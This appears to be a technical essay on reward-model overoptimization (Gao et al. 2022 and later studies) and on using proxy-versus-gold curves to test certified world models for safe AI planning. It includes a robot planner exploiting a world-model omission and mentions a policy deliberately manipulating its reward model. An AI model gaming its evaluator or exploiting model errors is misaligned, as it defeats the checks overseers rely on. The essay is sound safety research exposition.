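# Proxy-versus-gold overoptimization curves as a template for testing certified world models

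## World models, planners and the safety question

A proxy-versus-gold overoptimization curve shows how the real quality of a result changes as an optimizer works harder on an imperfect measure of that quality. The optimizer tries to raise the score from one evaluator, the proxy, while a second, the gold evaluator, is used only to score the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots such curves for language models. The proxy is a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

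The same design can test the claim that an AI system is safe because its developers checked its plans against a trustworthy model of the world. The world model replaces the proxy reward model, and a better simulator, or the world itself, serves as the gold evaluator.

A world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, or gives a probability for each possible next state. Feeding each prediction back into the model with the next action in a plan produces a forecast of the whole plan. Some world models are neural networks that learn from video or sensor logs, and others are simulators that engineers wrote by hand. Neither kind specifies which outcomes people want.

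A planner is any procedure that searches for actions that score well in such a model. The simplest kind draws action sequences at random, runs each through the model and keeps the best. More advanced planners draw new candidates close to the previous best ones, or search a tree of moves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that the planner's search determines which parts of a learned model matter most. A model can be wrong about the far end of a building without causing harm until a planner routes something through that area.

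### The guaranteed-safe proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) centre a family of safety methods on checking plans against a model. They argue that testing alone cannot support high confidence, because red-teamers (people whose job is to make a system misbehave) may miss a failure. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet a stricter standard, and the paper calls for AI systems in comparable positions to carry a quantitative guarantee.

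Three parts together produce the guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier determines whether the system meets the specification in the model, or the probability that it does, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. The strongest certificate is a formal proof, but the definition also allows a sound upper bound on the probability of failure or, weaker still, an estimate that converges with more computing time.

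In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history of observations and actions. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of a policy π and a world model m. For collisions, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that the policy never hits anybody in the model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. ψ does not take the real world as an input, and the definition states the guarantee only "with respect to the world model".

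Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and much of what they write on world models concerns the gap between m and the world. Their definition requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects conservatively. A conservative model allows for more than can really happen. For each state and action, it can return a set of probability distributions instead of one. The verifier must then clear the plan for every distribution in the set, so the true behaviour only has to lie within the set. They suggest treating human behaviour this way, which they doubt any interpretable model could predict accurately.

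Proponents of certified world models want the safety calculation to include any remaining model error. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model should then meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

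The way to validate a world model depends on how it was built. The paper ranks world models on a scale. A black-box simulator learned from data is near the bottom, at level 1. A level 2 model is a machine-learned distribution over causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Human experts fully audit a level 3 model, and a level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. The paper also proposes monitoring the deployed system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and having a trustworthy backup controller take over if they appear. A proof of soundness would cover any plan. Without one, only the monitoring directly tests the model on the plans that a planner actually picks, and it does so when a plan is already under way.

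Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple gave as his affiliation, is funding the idea with public money through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme. ARIA describes the programme's proof certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, composed with a world model, satisfies its specification. It also funds theory on how to over-approximate application domains soundly. In the second version of the programme's thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original version, from early 2024, aimed to show frontier AI delivering economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems.

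### A wet floor

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines on evening rounds. Its world model includes the floor plan, the robot's motors and brakes, and people who may step out of any doorway. It also includes a constant for the floor's grip, which the engineers measured once, on a dry afternoon. The specification allows at most 2 collisions per 1,000 deliveries.

The fastest route runs through a service passage with a blind corner, where a person may appear half a metre ahead. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². At 2 m/s on a dry floor with μ = 0.6, the robot stops after 0.34 m. The verifier checks the cases in the model and certifies the plan, with a remaining risk of 1 in 1,000 for causes such as a failed sensor. Every step of the proof is correct, but a cleaner mops the passage each evening,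 which lowers μ to 0.2 and increases the braking distance to 1.02 m.

Conservative over-approximation would have caught this if somebody had thought to apply it to the friction. If the engineers had entered friction as a range from 0.2 to 0.6, the verifier would have rejected the plan and allowed at most 1.4 m/s at the corner. The robot would also have been slower on dry evenings. Intervals don't help with a hazard that has no variable in the model, and people are bad at listing what they have left out.

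Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a nearly identical case. A package-delivery agent trains in the main corridor of a warehouse and then chooses a rarely visited shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the agent has never encountered them. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified, which requires a running estimate of where the model is reliable.

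Writing the model as exact code does not help either. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) studies world models written as programs that reproduce a declared set of dynamics without error. It acknowledges that this moves the gap between model and world instead of removing it, because any remaining error, such as a mopped floor that nobody declared, lies in the specification or in perception.

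### Why a longer search can make it worse

Suppose the world model omits a puddle, and one certified plan in a hundred crosses the wet passage at speed. A robot that picked a certified plan at random would meet the hazard on one delivery in a hundred. But a planner picks the highest-rated plan. The wet plans are the fastest in the model because nothing in it slows them down, so the planner keeps one whenever it finds one. If it draws n certified plans at random, the chance that at least one is wet, and therefore that it picks a wet plan, is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

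Suppose also that a wet plan ends in a collision on 1 delivery in 20, and that the true risk of every other plan is the certified 1 in 1,000.

| Candidates searched | Chance that the chosen plan crosses the wet floor | Collisions per 1,000 deliveries, in the model | Collisions per 1,000 deliveries, in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 32 |
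| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1 | 50 |

With a single candidate, the true rate is 1.5, which is inside the limit of 2, so an inspector who tested the system with that weak planner would correctly pass it. The model, the specification and the certified risk are the same in every row, and only the search gets longer.

The example is contrived, because it puts the overlooked hazard on the route that the model rates best. If the wet passage were a detour, a longer search would drop the wet plans more reliably and the true rate would fall towards 1. If wetness were unrelated to how fast a plan looks, the share of wet plans would stay at one in a hundred however long the planner searched.

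Still, the bad case is more worrying, because any planner that selects the plans its model rates highest will pick up plans the model overrates along with good ones. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, use this to explain why longer searches in several learned world models ended in worse plans. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) adds that the problem depends on distance from the model's training data. Near that data the model predicts well, and a planner that fails there has never sampled the right action. Farther out the model's errors grow, the planner selects the actions the model overrates most, and a larger search exploits the errors further.

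The evidence is mixed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated task. All of them chose plans that earned less than the model had predicted, but the shortfall was nearly the same for each. The paper found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer led to more exploitation than sampling alone. A stronger planner may find the model's errors more often than chance would, but this has to be tested.

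The same selection can invalidate the (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation. The robot seldom enters the passage on ordinary rounds, so an ε estimated from them will be tiny, but a strong planner chooses rounds that take it there nearly every evening. The formula requires an ε that holds for the chosen plan, and a certificate that bounds the model's error only on average does not provide one.

### The terms of the experiment

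The proxy is the evaluator that someone optimizes against or uses to approve plans. In the robot example, it is the certified world model. The gold evaluator is more trusted, such as a set of trial runs in the real passage, and the experimenter uses it only to score results. Once its scores influence which plan the robot follows, it becomes a second proxy and is no longer an independent check.

The reference policy is the behaviour from which the search starts. In the study by Gao and colleagues, it was a language model trained on human demonstrations but not yet optimized against the reward model. For the robot, it might be the usual way it drives. Optimization pressure is how strongly the planner selects for high proxy scores. One measure is the number of candidates in the table. Another is how far the optimized behaviour has moved from the reference policy, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler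 (KL) divergence.

To compute it, take each possible outcome, multiply its new probability by the natural logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and add up the results. The unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy takes the passage on 10% of deliveries and the long corridor on 90%, and that after some optimization the split is even:

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats.

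A policy that always takes the passage has a KL divergence of ln 10 = 2.30 nats from the reference, and an unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. Gao and colleagues plot their curves against the square root of KL, d, which is 0.71 for the even split and 1.52 for the policy that always takes the passage. KL measures any change in behaviour, whether or not it is relevant. If a robot started beeping more often at doors, its KL from the reference policy would rise with no effect on collisions. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods of optimization.

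Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimization is the range of optimization pressure where this happens and the proxy score still improves while the gold score gets worse. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the law in relation to the safety specification. A formal stand-in for "harm" may match human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it under optimization, so they conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system plans well. In the hospital, though, the specification was correct, since a collision meant the same thing in the model as in the passage. The planner went wrong through model exploitation, which means it chose plans because the world model was wrong about them.

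Certified risk is the probability of an unsafe outcome according to the world model, and gold risk is the same probability according to the gold evaluator. Excess risk is gold risk minus certified risk. For the robot, it grows from 0.5 to 49 per 1,000 deliveries as the search lengthens. Some excess is tolerable because no model is exact, and the hospital's limit left room for 1 per 1,000. The safety question is whether excess risk stays within the margin left by the limit as planners get stronger.

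## How reward-model overoptimization was measured

Plotting a proxy-versus-gold curve requires many gold scores, because the experimenter has to score results for each proxy at every level of optimization pressure, precisely enough to detect small differences. Collecting these scores from a panel of people comparing answers costs too much. Gao and colleagues say this is why researchers had often noticed overoptimization in language models but had not measured it carefully. They avoided the expense by using a large reward model as the gold evaluator instead of people.

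### The experiment

Developers often fit a language model to human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): they train a reward model on people's comparisons, and then train the language model to write answers that it scores highly. Gao and colleagues kept this procedure but changed the source of the comparisons:

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
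2. The gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimized the language model's answers against one proxy at a time.
5. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

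The proxies learned about the gold model only through those labels and, being smaller, could only approximate it. In the experiment, the gold score is correct by definition. In ordinary use, labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. The researchers say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this difference.

The experiments used two optimizers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. The hospital robot's search works the same way, but with plans instead of answers. In reinforcement learning, proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model in many small steps to make answers with high proxy scores more likely.

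One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Gold scores for single prompts vary erratically like this, and their rise and fall becomes a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts.

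### Two formulas for the gold score

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting model depends on n alone. Rank all the answers that the model could write by their proxy scores, and let u be the share of answers that rank below a given one. For a random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is the divergence (all logarithms here are natural):

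KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

When the search picks the best of 1,000 answers, the divergence is 5.9 nats, and with 60,000 answers it is 10.0 nats. These values don't depend on how good the proxy is, so they measure only how strongly the search selects. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent formula for the divergence, so the researchers tracked it during training.

They set the average score of the starting model to 0 and scaled the gold scores so that their standard deviation was 1. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R then followed one formula for each optimizer:

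Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains erode. Each optimizer has its own α and β, and their values depend on the proxy.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) The score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the start, as Gao and colleagues point out.

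Suppose that α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. These values are invented for illustration.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 answers would have seen the gold score fall by 0.04, which is easy to mistake for noise. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers.

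For reinforcement learning, invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 put the peak at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a height of 0.90. This peak is much harder to locate than the best-of-n peak because its position depends exponentially on α/β. If the true β were 0.18, the peak would move from 20 to 35 nats, while the same change in the best-of-n example moves it only from 4.0 to 4.9 nats. Choosing a safe stopping point from a fitted curve therefore requires very good estimates of the coefficients.

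### What the formulas could predict

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had only seen results up to n = 1,000. They then extended the search to n = 60,000, and the gold scores followed the curve. This extension used 60 times as many answers, although d grew only by a factor of 1.3. The successful prediction is better evidence than a fit to existing data, since a formula with two free coefficients can fit many humps. The researchers also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning formula from small divergences to larger ones, but this was a weaker test because they had not chosen that formula before seeing the later data.

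The proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, but no formula fitted them well, and extrapolations came out too low. This matters for the adapted design because excess risk depends on both evaluators, and the 2022 formulas predict only the gold score in the corresponding proxy-gold gap.

The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, both followed approximately logarithmic trends, and β fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every proxy size, and only β changed. An experimenter can therefore estimate the peak for a large proxy from measurements of several smaller ones. Whether certified world models would show such regular trends is an open question.

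More training data also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the trends in α and β were less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the researchers say it may be an artefact of their set-up.

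"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. It therefore didn't seem to find the proxy's errors much sooner, as a more capable model might be expected to. This gives little reason to think that a stronger planner would be harmless, because the comparison covered only two sizes and a larger language model doesn't select more strongly among its answers, as a longer search would.

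### Comparing optimizers

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting model grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have already changed. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to reach its peak gold score and to go past it. At 10 nats, best-of-n sampling can therefore be severely overoptimized while reinforcement learning is still at an early stage of improvement. This is why Gao and colleagues warn against comparing optimizers by KL.

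The curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, and then reached a higher gold peak. Choosing the horizontal axis is even harder for robot planners, since many have no natural reference policy.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward during training to keep the model near its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence from the starting model but did not improve the gold score. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would. Because the penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, the researchers switched it off in their other experiments. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

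### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues use these categories to interpret α and β.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error, the highest proxy scores will tend to belong to answers with both good quality and lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose that the gold score X and the error Z are independent, follow normal distributions and have averages of zero. An answer with proxy score x then has an expected gold score of

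x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6. The proxy score is too high, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average, so the gold curve never turns down. Gao and colleagues associate this effect with α, and the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α indicates how much of the apparent gain is noise.

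Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relation between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, a simplified model fits well in the observed range, but terms that were negligible there become large outside it. In the second, the relation itself changes at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above those it was designed for. The mopped hospital passage is also an example of the second version, because the braking formula, which assumed dry-floor friction, was right everywhere else. *Embedded Agency* adds that such a sharp change is harder to anticipate than regressional error.

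Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term, and with it the fall in the gold score, to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy may keep rewarding extra length even after it stops helping. On this interpretation, β is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

This reading is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The argument that noise cannot bend the curve down assumes that errors are normally distributed or tightly bounded, and the researchers acknowledge that other error distributions could also produce a fall. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on the tail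 of the error distribution. Harm is more likely with long tails, where huge errors are not vanishingly rare. A gold curve that turns down could therefore reflect unfamiliar cases, long-tailed errors or both, and its shape alone is not enough to tell which.

Gao and colleagues also consider covering the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy trained on fresh feedback at each stage. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score would be βd log k higher than with a single stage. Fresh data would offset the β term but would not reduce the losses associated with α. This result is calculated from the formula rather than measured, and it must fail for very short stages.

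In causal Goodhart, acting on the system changes the relation that made the proxy useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind model that guides the building of windmills, which then slow the wind. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely. In their example, informative answers may be both long and good. Length then correlates with quality without causing it, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. They expect this effect to look like regressional Goodhart in their curves.

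Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The corresponding case for a language model would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues write that their models were not powerful enough to do this, and that their formulas may fail for models that are. They therefore advise caution in extrapolating. That caution matters more now than it did in 2022, when the experiments used models from the GPT-3 series.

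### Ensembles of reward models

Later studies repeated the experiment with other models and tried to prevent the fall in the gold score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment from openly available components, with proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In many runs they also reversed a quarter of the training labels, because human labellers disagree roughly that often. The gold score again rose and then fell.

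As a remedy, they trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in one of three ways. The first method takes the average of the five scores. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four proxies score a bad answer at about 1, the fifth mistakenly scores it at 4, and all five score a better answer at 1.2. Averaging picks the bad answer because its mean score is 1.6. Both cautious rules pick the better answer, because the bad answer's lowest score is about 1 and its uncertainty-weighted score, with λ = 0.5, is about 0.9.

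With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Their final gold scores were about 30% higher than a single proxy's when the labels were clean, and 70 to 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging still overoptimized with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but removing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably lowered quality.

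The best-of-n result is less conclusive than the reinforcement-learning result, because Coste and colleagues struggled to produce overoptimization at 8.4 nats with clean labels, even when they used single proxies. In reinforcement learning with the small penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable when runs lasted 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

An ensemble can only detect an error on which its members disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalized better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Similarly, if five world models all lack a variable for wet floors, using the lowest of their safety estimates does not correct for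 the omission.

Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the hump-shaped gold-score curve with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. In its tests, three small output layers on one shared network did about as well as three complete reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) also reviews averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, and routing each input to specialized parts of a network, which generally slows scoring.

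### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three of these algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on a summarization task in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model close to its reference model. The gold score was how often GPT-4 rated a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

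All three algorithms produced hump-shaped win-rate curves. With loose constraints, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula, so the data support a hump in d but don't single out the logarithmic version.

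Unlike in the 2022 study, the size of the language model made a clear difference. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no overoptimization. The two studies need not conflict, because in direct alignment one network serves as both the policy and an implicit reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies were also more robust in the 2022 study.

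Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the trained model. For example, with three possible answers, A, B and C, the data might contain only one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any new model that also does so minimizes DPO's training loss. This includes a model that splits all its probability evenly between A and B, but also one that puts nearly all of it on C, which appears in no comparison, and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

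Scores on held-out data do not reliably reveal such problems. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between how accurately a model's implicit reward ranked pairs of answers and how good its summaries were. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in seed, and the one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did. Gao and colleagues had reported weak evidence to the contrary, that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. That may hold roughly across proxies that differ greatly in size and data, but validation loss cannot be used to pick the safe proxy from several similar ones.

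### Separating pressure from data

The 2022 study varied both optimization pressure and the amount of training data but found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. The gain is therefore limited by whichever is smaller, log M or K.

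The argument assumes that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of its reference can gain at most σ√(2K) on average, however good its information. The data impose a separate ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of these will be relevant to a given prompt. The best of about 2pM normal draws lies at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. Together these limits give

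gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The paper also constructs a dataset and a proxy that reach this bound up to a constant factor. The √K part agrees with the early rise in the 2022 curves, where the gold score grows in proportion to d.

The practical advice is to let K grow with log(pM), so each doubling of the data justifies only 0.69 nats more optimization. The bound levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so it limits the possible gain but doesn't describe the damage from optimizing further. In the theory's own construction, optimizing harder never lowers the expected gold reward, because the proxy there, unlike real proxies, is the best possible estimate from the data.

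A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so rapid growth with data is very unlikely. But log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy are little evidence for the square root. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

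Label noise made the results less clear. When a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, √log M explained 95 to 96% of the variation, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they were skewed, although the formula still fitted reasonably well. All the results come from selecting or reweighting answers that one fixed model had already generated. Aouad and colleagues leave training policies and testing with human preferences to future work.

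## What it means to certify the world model being optimized against

The reward models in the 2022 experiment came with no promise about their errors, so it was no great surprise that optimization found some. A certified world model does come with a promise. Whether a stronger planner can get around it depends on which of four claims "certified" stands for:

1. Containment: the model returns a set of possible outcomes, and the real outcome always lies in the set.
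2. A uniform error bound: the model's predictions are off by at most a stated amount in every state and for every action.
3. An average error bound: the predictions are off by at most a stated amount on average over some test data.
4. A verified plan: the verifier proved something about the plan inside the model, but nobody validated the model.

A containment claim or a uniform bound, if true, holds against any planner. An average bound can be true but stop offering protection once a planner chooses which states to visit. Verifying a plan in an unvalidated model offers no protection against the model's errors, even if the search is weak.

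The hospital robot had only a verified plan. The proof was about the model, so a longer search could not make it wrong, but the gold risk could still take any value. Dalrymple and colleagues partly defend model-based certificates by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An inspector who read μ = 0.6 in the robot's model could have asked about wet floors. If the model were a neural network trained on video of dry corridors, it would contain the same assumption without stating it anywhere an inspector could read it.

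### Containing every real behaviour

Engineers who verify vehicles and robots have a precise version of the containment claim, which they call reachset conformance. A model's reachable set at a given time is the set of all outputs it allows at that time. The model conforms to a physical system if, at every time step, its reachable set contains every output the system can produce, for every permitted starting state and every permitted sequence of inputs. If a conforming model's reachable sets never touch the unsafe region, the system never enters it.

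*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks reachset conformance as weaker than trace conformance, which compares whole sequences of outputs, and simulation conformance, which matches the two systems step by step. However, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as both necessary and sufficient for transferring plain safety properties from the model to the system.

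A stronger planner cannot break this guarantee, because a planner can only choose inputs and the guarantee covers every permitted input. The drawback is that the model has to be cautious. Engineers cover the gap between a simple model and a complicated machine by widening the set of outcomes the model allows, and *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) warns that a model with too wide a set becomes useless for verification. For example, if a robot's model allows for ice on every floor, none of the robot's plans will be approved.

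It is harder to know that the claim is true. Engineers can check conformance on recorded runs, but *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that they cannot prove it in general from a finite number of samples. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) illustrate this limit with a real car brake on a test bench in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

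They recorded eight braking runs from the equivalent of 100 km/h. The runs differed in temperature and in whether the disk was dry, wet or corroded. When an ordinary model was fitted to six of the runs at once, its mean squared error in predicting braking torque was more than twice that of any model fitted to a single run. They then let six quantities in the model vary within intervals, and used a linear program to choose interval widths that kept the reachable sets small but still contained every measurement from the six runs. The sets also contained the other two runs, but this was an easy test because both were dry runs and the six included the wet and corroded disks.

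The method comes with a statistical guarantee. The expected probability that a new run stays inside the sets is at least

1 − (number of fitted parameters) / (number of runs + 1)

With six widths and six runs, the formula gives a guarantee of at best 1 − 6/7, or 14%. A 99% guarantee would need 599 runs. Lützow and colleagues also put intervals around the predictions of a small neural network for brake pressure, fitting 18 widths to eight runs. The formula then gives 1 − 18/9 = −1, which is no guarantee. They say that eight runs are enough to demonstrate the workflow but not to give useful coverage.

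More runs would not be enough to extend the guarantee to a planner. The formula assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, roughly that it comes from the same process and could have appeared anywhere among them. All eight runs used the same brake command, a constant 54 bar, so the guarantee would not cover a planner that pumped the brake or pressed harder. Lützow and colleagues say that a practical data set would need varied inputs. The fitted widths suggest how the model could fail under such a planner. The linear program put no uncertainty on friction and assigned the variation between runs to the pressure and torque terms. Torque is proportional to friction times pressure, so an allowance that covers a friction error at 54 bar may be too small at 80 bar.

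When the researchers doubled the gain of the pressure controller, as a software update might, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the braking, and they had to widen the intervals. The change was mild, and nobody had been searching for a weak spot. The brake model is therefore stated as a containment claim, but the evidence supports only a claim about the average case. The same will be true of any set-valued world model calibrated on recorded data.

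Large world models will have to be assembled from parts. Lützow and colleagues prove that containment still holds when engineers connect conforming models in series, in parallel or in feedback loops. The statistical guarantee also holds, but only if each part's test runs resemble the conditions it will face inside the whole system.

### When one of several models is right

Another way to make a containment claim is to list several models and assert that one of them is accurate. Fulton and Platzer (2019) build a learning system on this assumption in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Each candidate model consists of differential equations for the environment, a control program, and a machine-checked proof that the program keeps the system safe if the equations are right. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. It drops any candidate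 that the observed motion contradicts, which gives it more actions to choose from.

Their theorem states that if one of the original candidates is accurate, the system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is that observations never contradict the accurate model, so it always stays on the list, and every action the learner takes is safe according to it. The theorem doesn't depend on how the learner picks among the permitted actions, so it covers both strong and weak optimizers.

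They tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor, redrawn for each episode, distorted the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the learner had no crashes, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204. The result agrees with the theorem but doesn't test its premise that the true model is on the list, because the experimenters made sure it was.

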